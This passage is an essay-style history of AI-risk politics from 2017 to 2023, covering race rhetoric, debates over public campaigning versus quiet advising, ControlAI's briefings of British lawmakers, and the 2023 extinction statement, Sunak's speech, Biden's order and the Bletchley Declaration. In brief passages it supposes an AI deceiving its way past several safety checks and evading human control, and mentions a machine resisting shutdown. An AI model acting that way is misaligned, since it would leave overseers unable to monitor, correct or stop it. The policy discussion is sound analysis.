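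Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It creates urgency that cuts short the slow public discussion AI needs, and it casts other countries as enemies, which makes cooperation harder and may start the race it describes. A real race would be worse, because competitors would have reason to skimp on safety and might end up in a war. Even a peaceful victory could concentrate too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted leaders to present AI as a shared project and to cooperate on it. Musk had voiced a similar fear in September 2017. After Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

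A mistaken belief about a rival has driven an arms race before. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and in 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Fear of the gap still helped to justify a large American build-up.

The argument against race rhetoric is weaker when the rival really is competing. China set its AI targets before most of the American speeches, and milder ones might not have changed those targets. Rivals can also make limited agreements while competing. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, much as NSCAI had proposed.

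Competition in commercial and military AI was therefore real, but the strategies of 2017 to 2021 are poor evidence of a race to AGI because they hardly discuss it. Even in August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* described the effect of AGI on competition between the two countries as having received less rigorous attention than the technology itself. Officials had got used to seeing precautions as a disadvantage before the question of AGI came up, and most had probably not made a deliberate decision against a slower approach to it.

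They did support some strict rules. CNAS had recommended export controls on chip-making equipment in 2019, and in October 2022 the US government sharply restricted sales of that equipment and of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to American companies. Ducey had told Musk five years earlier that policymakers do not get in front of innovators, but the government was willing to do so to hold back a rival.

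## Why many worried experts avoided public debate, and the case against silence

While governments were writing their AI strategies from 2017 to 2022, almost nobody campaigned for them to say more about the risk of losing control of AI. The people who feared this most discussed it openly, and Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Toby Ord all wrote books about it. But they rarely asked the public to demand anything of politicians, and many of their colleagues thought doing so would be a mistake.

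### Advice from before 2023

Much of the money and staff for work on AI risk came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. Some of its leaders distrusted mass communication. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that mass media garble complicated ideas, so supporters should spread them through slower channels such as personal conversation.

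The 2019 guide to US AI policy from 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, recommended jobs in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A congressional aide can hardly run a public campaign, so people who took such jobs had to do most of their persuading in private, though the guide did not advise them to hide their views.

The worried experts also disagreed about what to ask for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, saw no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding it up would be good or bad.

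Politicians may have had a simpler reason to keep quiet, the fear of ridicule. In her memoir *What Happened* (2017), Hillary Clinton wrote that she came home from every campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff "lived in fear that I'd start talking about 'the rise of the robots'" at an Iowa town hall. "Maybe I should have," she added. The passage suggests that her staff feared ridicule, but she wrote it after losing the election, and she does not say that anyone told her to avoid the subject. In November 2017, a year after her campaign had given her a much larger audience, she told a radio host that "a lot of really smart people" were sounding an alarm about AI that nobody was hearing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hillary Clinton*.

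Two AI researchers gave the most systematic account of how discussion could go wrong. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described four ways:

- **Alarmism:** people raise so many unreasonable worries that others stop listening.
- **Politicisation:** opinions become tied to political ideologies, as they have on climate change.
- **Secrecy:** researchers come to regard information about the danger as too dangerous to share. (MIRI had announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.)
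- **Science fiction:** people associate the subject with entertaining stories and take it less seriously than they should.

Critch and Krueger treated the failure to communicate as a hazard in its own right, although a reader could find several reasons here to stay quiet. They wanted somebody to check whether AI researchers felt comfortable telling the public what they really thought.

They also knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave is that the same technical problems usually arise in smaller, more concrete forms, so researchers explain them that way. For example, Dario Amodei and his colleagues used a cleaning robot in 2016. A researcher could choose such an example for clarity, not to hide anything, and still leave officials thinking the problem was about cleaning robots.

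Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, described a narrower silence three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people around her discussed extinction freely but treated slowing AI down as close to taboo. She satirized them as thinking they might be clever enough to build a perfectly good, godlike machine, but that it was delusional to hope people could agree not to build a dangerous one. She stressed that she was describing only her own corner of the field.

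Some of the motives she listed had little to do with strategy. People hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. They enjoyed the research, disliked conflict, and didn't want to look like Luddites.

### The arguments for restraint, and the replies

**False alarms damage credibility.** If experts warn of a disaster that never comes, people may ignore them when they are right. Even a careful forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 will look wrong if none occurs, despite having given that outcome a 90% chance, because few people will remember the percentage.

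But silence would also damage experts' credibility if a disaster followed, because people would ask why they had withheld the warning. Silence also distorts what officials hear. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, a minister who consults them will be less worried than the researchers are.

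**Once an issue is tied to one party, it is hard to separate them.** Few voters have time to study AI, so most will take their cue from politicians they already trust. If one party adopts the cause of reducing AI risk, the other has a reason to oppose it whatever the evidence. Gun control in the United States is a cautionary example. The National Rifle Association concentrated largely on hunting and marksmanship until 1977, when members who wanted to fight gun laws took it over, and gun control later became one of the most partisan issues in the country.

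Advising officials privately does not keep AI safety from becoming partisan, because those officials work for a government led by a party. In February 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht described in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* how safety proposals had become linked with Joe Biden's administration. He wrote that a Republican who heard them under a new name would ask, "isn't this exactly what the other guys wanted last year".

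**Attention speeds up the race to build AGI.** An official who learns that AGI could give its owner enormous power may decide to build it first. By 2025, Eric Schmidt's think tank was already advising the president on how to beat China to AGI.

Grace answered with a simple game. Two countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which uses up one unit. If only one builds, it takes ten units from the other. But if either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, which is ten units each. The table gives one country's average result.

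| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so both would hold back if they trusted each other to do so. But with her other numbers unchanged, a country should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

This only partly answers the worry. Grace reported that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5–10%, which in this game favours racing. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. Anyone who thinks it is far worse should hold back at a much lower chance of extinction. In one case in a more detailed model, the chance of doom is 7% and a rival is racing as fast as it can, but Grace found that a country still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because the rival benefits from half of that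 work. She concluded that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume. The practical danger is that officials will believe experts about AI's power but not about its risks.

**Early laws may be bad ones.** Legislators may regulate the wrong thing and leave the law in place for decades. To show that societies do hold back valuable technologies, Grace cited an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, so her example also shows how long a harmful rule can survive, though she did not intend it to.

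AI changes faster than vaccines. Leicht later pointed out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a pause on models at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would already have been unworkable. The best reply is that waiting will not help if the technology keeps accelerating, because legislators will understand next year's systems no better. They can instead let an agency update technical limits, and start with rules that would be useful under almost any forecast, such as whistleblower protection.

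**Campaigners would lose their friends in AI companies.** Many people who worried about AI knew the people building it and hoped to influence them. Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought that pushing for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She replied that developers have no right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down is not a betrayal. Many developers also share the fear, and people outside the safety community, who had no such friendships to lose, could campaign instead.

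These arguments rested on a belief that ordinary people could not follow the case for AI risk. Grace disagreed, based on her conversations with Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist, though this is a very small sample.

### What the inside game won

The alternative to a public campaign was the inside game, which meant seeking influence through government jobs, private briefings and expert advice. It worked best in 2023. Leicht explains that politicians then knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates could explain it, and they warned of the risks as they did so. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was the most notable politician they persuaded.

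*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published by the news site Transformer in late 2025, lists the main gains. They include Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required some transparency from AI companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired top researchers from those companies to test their models. Advocates also helped to get testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act. Inside the companies, safety researchers won computing power for their work, though critics feared that this mainly improved the companies' image.

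Much of this was easy to undo, though Britain's institute has lasted longer. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and later.

The advocates had won over officials but not voters, so politicians had little to lose by reversing course. Leicht noted that people supported AI safety rules when pollsters asked about them, but did not name the subject among their priorities. Republicans attacked AI safety because of its ties to the Democrats, but those ties were too weak for Democrats to protest much when the new administration turned against it.

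Secrecy also made help look like hidden influence. This happened in 2023, when reporters found that donors worried about AI were paying for advisers in Congress.

### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, attacked the inside game as dishonest in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023). They said many people in AI safety had told them privately that work on AGI should stop, but publicly supported only weaker policies that seemed politically possible. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true.

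They mainly criticized responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or to pause, as its models become more dangerous. They complained that Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, had used these policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Their best argument was that when all experts are tactful, policymakers can't tell what they believe. Suppose 100 experts privately want to stop AGI, but each thinks the idea is too extreme to mention and endorses a milder policy. A minister who counts the endorsements will find 100 for the milder policy and none for stopping, and will reasonably conclude that only cranks want to stop. Leahy and Alfour wrote "YOU ARE the Overton window" to people who felt trapped by that window, the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable.

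A reader replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. That is right, provided the person admits to preferring $20 when asked. An adviser who wants $20 but tells a minister that $15 is ideal is being dishonest. Leahy and Alfour accused many people of similar dishonesty, but their evidence was mostly private conversations that nobody else could check.

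Another reader thought they had misjudged the companies. The heads of leading AI companies had publicly acknowledged the danger, most famously in a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and the reader said this had made the campaigners' job "FAR easier". Friendly relations between safety advocates and AI companies may have helped produce that support, though nobody knows what open confrontation would have produced.

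### Briefing Parliament about extinction

Staff at ControlAI, a British campaign group, later sent lawmakers cold emails, met those who replied, and told them plainly about superintelligence and the risk of extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 had supported its campaign. He credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

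Alfour, who devised the plan, said policy experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about such things and had advised him to discuss current issues instead. He concluded that the experts were wrong, that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, and that persuading them was "literally the easiest step" once someone explained the danger. He said the safety community was ten years late in informing the public, and he blamed a habit of avoidance, the "spectre" of his title.

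The figures do refute the experts' strongest claim, that politicians would not listen to warnings about extinction from AI. More than 100 British politicians signed a statement about the risk. It said that leading scientists and company heads regarded the risk as a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

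The lawmakers' support is weaker evidence of whether they will do anything. One reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, about 5% of its 650 members. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader searched for public comments on AI by five of the supporters and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. A parliamentary motion of 3 February 2026 about the dangers of chatbots had collected 33 signatures from MPs, so the support of 35 MPs may show only that a fair number of them dislike AI.

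Dividing 112 by 150 doesn't give a persuasion rate, because lawmakers who answer an email about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who delete it. Another reader pointed out that signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that would stop companies from building a profitable product. Alfour answered that he wanted to move lawmakers through a series of steadily harder public commitments.

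The claim that advocates lost ten years is harder still to test. ControlAI's campaign began after ChatGPT had shown the public what AI could do, and Alfour wrote that the evidence he shared most often was the 2023 statement on extinction, signed by company heads and top academics. A campaigner in 2015 had neither ChatGPT nor the statement to point to. Brad Sherman had been telling Congress about superhuman machines since 2003 and had achieved little beyond a clause in a nanotechnology law. The briefings show that silence was a mistake in 2025, and perhaps in 2023, but not that a campaign in 2015 would have worked.

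ControlAI also addressed the public directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established video-maker drew 1.6 million. These figures count people who started a video and don't measure whether it changed their minds.

Even people who admired the briefings doubted that the same message would work on voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) praises ControlAI's work in Parliament, but cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked more about extinction. The survey does not show that the talk caused the fall. People may have grown used to chatbots or turned their attention to jobs. Still, the fall suggests that informing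 people may not be enough.

### A mass movement or a quiet word

By 2025 some activists wanted to go much further than briefings and build a mass movement, with protests and hunger strikes. Leicht thought this would backfire because movements need a simple, fixed demand, such as Britain leaving the European Union, while useful AI policies keep changing. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits. An AI movement trying to prevent extinction would have no such count, so it would have trouble knowing whether its demands were working. People angry about jobs or data centres could also easily take it over.

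Leicht also feared that organisers would undermine the support they already had. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. He believed public opposition had helped persuade them because it looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors paid to create a movement, opponents could dismiss all public concern as manufactured. Reckless protesters could also discredit the experts. He preferred small groups with a narrow cause and a real constituency, such as young people or artists.

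Supporters of a movement cited past campaigns. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can help moderates or hurt them. When the protest group Insulate Britain blocked major roads, the public disliked it, but home insulation got far more attention and moderate groups won policy changes. The head of PauseAI's British branch cited the campaign against slavery, which combined work in Parliament with popular pressure. But Parliament took 20 years after that campaign began to ban the slave trade, and about 30 more to abolish slavery, which is far too slow for anyone who expects AGI soon.

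The risk of violence turned out to be real. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the threat. After an attack the following year, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that safety advocates had warned the public before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. This conflicts with Leicht's advice, because he thought a broad movement would attract extremists, while the article suggested that frightened people were more dangerous without one.

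Other advocates defended working inside ministries, out of public view. They argued in 2026 that ControlAI's method suits Britain, where ministers come from Parliament, better than France, where two or three officials close to the president or a minister may matter more than the whole legislature. An advocate who opens a first meeting by talking about extinction might not get a second, so they first help officials with their current work and raise loss of control once the officials trust them. They count small gains as successes, such as adding questions about whistleblowers to the form on which AI companies report their safety practices to the G7 countries.

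Advising policymakers privately has weaknesses. Advisers can lose their access after an election. Outsiders can't correct bad advice because they can't see it. And advisers who depend on being welcome always have a reason to put off saying what policymakers don't want to hear.

Much of the disagreement is about whether many small safeguards together greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that five separate checks each miss 20% of dangerous failures. If the checks fail independently, all five will miss only about one failure in 3,000, and adding a sixth is well worth a year of meetings. But an AI system clever enough to get past one check by deception might get past them all, and then a sixth would add almost nothing. People who expect the checks to fail independently tend to be content working inside ministries, while those who expect them to fail together want to stop the system from being built.

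### Keeping the parties from taking sides

Nearly everyone in this argument wanted to avoid what had happened to climate policy. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the movement must avoid partisan polarisation "at all costs". Advocates have made several practical proposals:

- Support only bills with sponsors from both parties, and hire staff from both.
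- Brief both parties together every year, so that they start from the same facts.
- Set up a confidential database where AI companies report accidents and near misses, as American aviation has.
- Bring experts and ordinary citizens together to discuss the subject before the parties have fixed positions.
- Avoid comparisons with climate change and Covid-19, which many Americans hear as partisan.

Worried experts disagree about how closely to associate with people who campaign on present harms such as discrimination. *The current AI strategic landscape* reports signs that the two groups are moving closer and might form a united front. Others want to keep a polite distance, because many Republicans regard AI ethics as a left-wing cause. Keeping their distance may help with Republicans, but it also means giving up allies with more campaigning experience.

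Leicht doubted that better wording would achieve much. In early 2025 some advocates began saying "AI security" instead of "AI safety" to please Republicans. He expected politicians to notice that the same people were asking for the same things. He wrote that support from both parties "has to be bought" by giving up some demands.

The ozone layer is the usual example of success. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, with support from the conservative leaders Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. But scientists had measured the damage, and industry could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Leicht made a similar point about Congress, where the parties often cooperate quietly on cheap measures that few voters notice. Reporting accidents is cheap, but stopping the development of superintelligence would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal,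 giving them good reason to look for a party willing to take their side.

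## Governments begin to speak openly about extinction, 2023

Officials changed how they talked about the dangers of AI much faster than they changed the law. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's staff dreaded the day she would start talking about dangerous robots in public. In March 2023, people in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter asked whether AI would kill everyone. By early November, the British prime minister had quoted a warning about human extinction in a major speech, and 28 countries and the EU had endorsed a declaration on catastrophic harm from AI.

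### Laughter in the briefing room

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." If the laboratories would not stop quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium", according to the text reposted in *FLI open letter*.

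*Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) announced the letter to more than 25,000 subscribers. The same issue had an item on the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb secretly urged the US government in 1945 not to use it on Japan without warning. The institute made its own appeal in public, whereas many people who worried about AI had tended to raise their concerns more quietly.

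Governments did not take up the idea of a pause. On the day the letter made the news, Britain published a policy paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

The next day, 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, she replied that officials had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre also laughed and called his delivery "quite something". "It sounds crazy,"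 Doocy said. "But is it?" She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and again cited the comprehensive process, which she mentioned five times in all. She ended by thanking him "for the drama".

Doocy had phrased his question as a joke, and the transcript does not identify who laughed with him, so the laughter is weak evidence of how the White House viewed extinction. Jean-Pierre's serious answers are better evidence of what officials were prepared for. She answered a question about extinction by citing the Blueprint, which dealt with present harms such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and unsafe automated decisions.

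Doocy had also simplified the warning. The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the passage in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* is about "building a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current circumstances, not about AI development in general. Doocy then asked whether President Joe Biden worried that AI might become self-aware. MIRI had told the White House seven years earlier that its concern had little to do with machines becoming self-aware.

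On 4 April a reporter asked Biden himself whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be."

### A senator offers Altman a way out

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senators from both parties attended (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, opened by playing a computer-generated imitation of his voice reading a text that ChatGPT had written about stolen personal data, disinformation and inequality.

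Blumenthal later quoted Altman, who had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He immediately suggested a milder meaning, telling Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman accepted the suggestion and talked about jobs.

Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators what he feared most. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and added, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", as CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported. He did not use the word extinction, but he asked for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a company's licence for breaking the rules.

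Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, more bluntly asked the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" that might kill everybody, and to tell him in plain English what rules they would write. Neither party had yet adopted the issue as its own or rejected it.

### One sentence for politicians to quote

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His office's account listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the heads of all three companies signed a public statement that warned more plainly of a "risk of extinction from AI".

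The warning was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Russell, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leaders of Meta signed.

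The one-sentence May statement was more alarming than the March letter but much easier to endorse, because it did not ask anyone to do anything in particular. A company head who signed the March letter would have been agreeing to stop work, while a politician could quote the May statement and still support a treaty, a research grant or nothing at all. The signatories didn't say how likely extinction was or how it might happen. They compared the priority that the risks of AI and nuclear war deserved, but the center's press release went slightly further and compared the size of the risks, with a headline that put the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

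In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He paired concern about AI's dangers with ambition for Britain, saying in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that the country had to act quickly if it wanted to remain "one of the world's tech capitals". He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor from outside government, to chair a new government taskforce on AI models. Two months earlier, Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that the race to build "God-like AI" needed to slow down.

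Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear from Amodei, Bengio and Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks, "The future is not science fiction or fantasy" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). Twenty years earlier, members of the House had used "science fiction" to dismiss similar worries. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most powerful general-purpose models.

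Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the May statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September. In the same speech, she proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their models.

Also on 13 September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, held the first of nine closed forums where senators could question AI experts. The guests included Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Critics objected that legislators were taking advice mainly from executives who stood to profit.

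### Sunak promises to hide nothing

Sunak gave the fullest speech on the subject by any head of government at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the "easy speech" would have been about AI's opportunities, but that the responsible thing was to address people's fears. "I won't hide them from you," he said of the risks. He listed chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism and crime, and finally "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity might lose control of AI completely through superintelligence. He then read out the extinction statement in full.

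He quickly added that this was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He said some experts thought it would never happen.

These two messages can both be true. A minister who learns of a small crack in a dam can sensibly tell the people downstream to go to bed while engineers inspect it. Sunak said that however unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a duty to act. White House officials had not reasoned this way in 2016, when they argued that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified.

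Sunak promised people "peace of mind" three times, and said that Britain was doing far more than other countries to keep them safe. That reassurance depended on how well AI was tested, and he pointed out that the only people testing its safety were the companies developing it. He said governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". His answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test new models.

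This was close to Musk's 2017 suggestion to the American governors that government should learn about AI before writing rules for it. It was a reasonable first step, and few other governments had taken it. The weakness was that the institute would depend on the companies' permission to examine their models. Sunak said that they had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but he did not propose a law requiring them to continue. If the institute found something dangerous shortly before a launch, it could warn the company and the public but could not delay the launch.

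His spending showed the same mixture of caution and enthusiasm. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce, which he said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. On the day of the speech he promised another £100 million for using AI against currently incurable diseases, and he was also spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer.

Sunak was less candid about the probability of extinction than about its consequences. He called it unlikely, which the signatories of the May statement had not done. That judgement was his own or his advisers', and he gave no figure for it and no reason beyond the disagreement among experts. Still, he took the danger more seriously than the White House had in 2016, when officials linked the fear to science fiction and "influential industry leaders". Sunak attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts and to the developers themselves, and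 mentioned the doubters in one sentence.

Journalists took different messages from Sunak's speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom" for him. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported his view as "serious but nothing to lose sleep over", and added that experts thought he still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing.

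### What Biden's order required

Biden signed his executive order on AI four days later, on 30 October. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can normally bind private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. So Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

Under the order, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training run, how it was protecting the model from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests. Probably no existing model had reached that threshold. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, because officials worried about engineered viruses. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

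Most of the order was about other things. Officials were to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, protect workers and tenants from discrimination, and set up a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. RNZ (2023) summarised the order's targets as systems that could threaten national security, the economy, public health or safety. In the opening section, Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before national security.

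Biden's executive order includes loss of control in its definition of powerful models, though it never uses the words "extinction" or "existential". The definition gives three examples of a serious risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Few members of the public probably read the definition, but officials could use it to demand test results, which made the phrase about human control more consequential than anything Sunak had said about superintelligence.

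The order was still modest. It required companies to report dangerous test results but gave nobody the power to stop them from releasing the model, and the next president could repeal it with a signature, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

### Harris asks whose existence is at stake

On 1 November, the first day of Sunak's summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said that people often called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She agreed that these threats were profound and demanded global action. But she did not mention machines escaping human control, which was what most of the researchers worried about AI meant by an existential threat.

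She then applied "existential" to individual lives. If a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures, a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

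Her case for this was good. The people in her examples were real and a government could help them at once, whereas nobody could yet demonstrate a superintelligence. Officials who talk only about humanity as a whole can easily overlook people who have no lobby. The organisers of the May statement had also called it crucial to address the harms people already felt, so they could hardly object.

This broader use made the word "existential" less useful. A court can release and compensate a man it has wrongly imprisoned, and legislators can learn from his case. None of this is possible after an extinction, which is why Nick Bostrom and others had wanted a separate term for it. If "existential" covers every grave injury, an official who hears it can't tell whether the speaker is asking for an appeals process or a treaty.

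Harris wanted firmer rules than Sunak, though his language was more frightening. She called the companies' voluntary safety promises "an initial step", warned that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of people's wellbeing, and asked Congress to pass laws. Sunak had held back from regulating as a matter of principle. Officials' willingness to talk about extinction was therefore a poor guide to how strictly they wanted to regulate AI companies.

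The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presented her announcements as evidence of American leadership. She launched a US AI Safety Institute during Britain's AI safety summit, a few days after Sunak had promised the world's first such institute.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participating governments agreed that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from "the most significant capabilities of these AI models". They said this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

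The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Sunak had defended his invitation to China beforehand, saying that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include the leading AI powers. It was unusual for China and the United States to endorse the same statement about the dangers of a technology in which they were competing.

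The governments reached agreement by keeping the wording vague. "Unintended issues of control" could describe a machine that resists shutdown or an ordinary malfunction. The governments did not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. One reader of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post that reproduced the text, noticed that it did not go as far as mentioning AI takeover, but still gave the wording "maybe B+" and thought the list of countries was very good.

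In 2017 the European Parliament kept a forecast that AI could surpass human intellect but removed a warning about the dangers that might follow. In contrast, the governments at Bletchley acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe but did not say it might become more capable than people, so readers could not tell why humans might lose control of it.

The term "frontier AI" let officials discuss advanced AI without taking a position on whether AGI was possible, because it compared models with other models rather than with people. They defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Nobody would have to renegotiate the definition each year, because it moved with the technology. But a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 might look ordinary two years later without having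 become any safer.

The term "frontier" also narrowed the subject, leaving out harms such as discrimination by an old and simple algorithm in a benefits office. Only a handful of companies could build frontier models, which made the problem look manageable and the companies look indispensable. Four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had founded a Frontier Model Forum that July, and the British government added the word to its taskforce's name in September. The governments called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", but their agenda for future work was about frontier risk.

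The declaration was not binding. Its signatories promised to identify risks together, to act "as appropriate", and to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. The UK government announced that the declaration had fulfilled key objectives of the summit. On the second day, several governments and companies, but not China, agreed that states should help test new models before release, though this was also voluntary. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and that leading companies had published their safety policies after British encouragement.

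### Schumer's forum on doomsday

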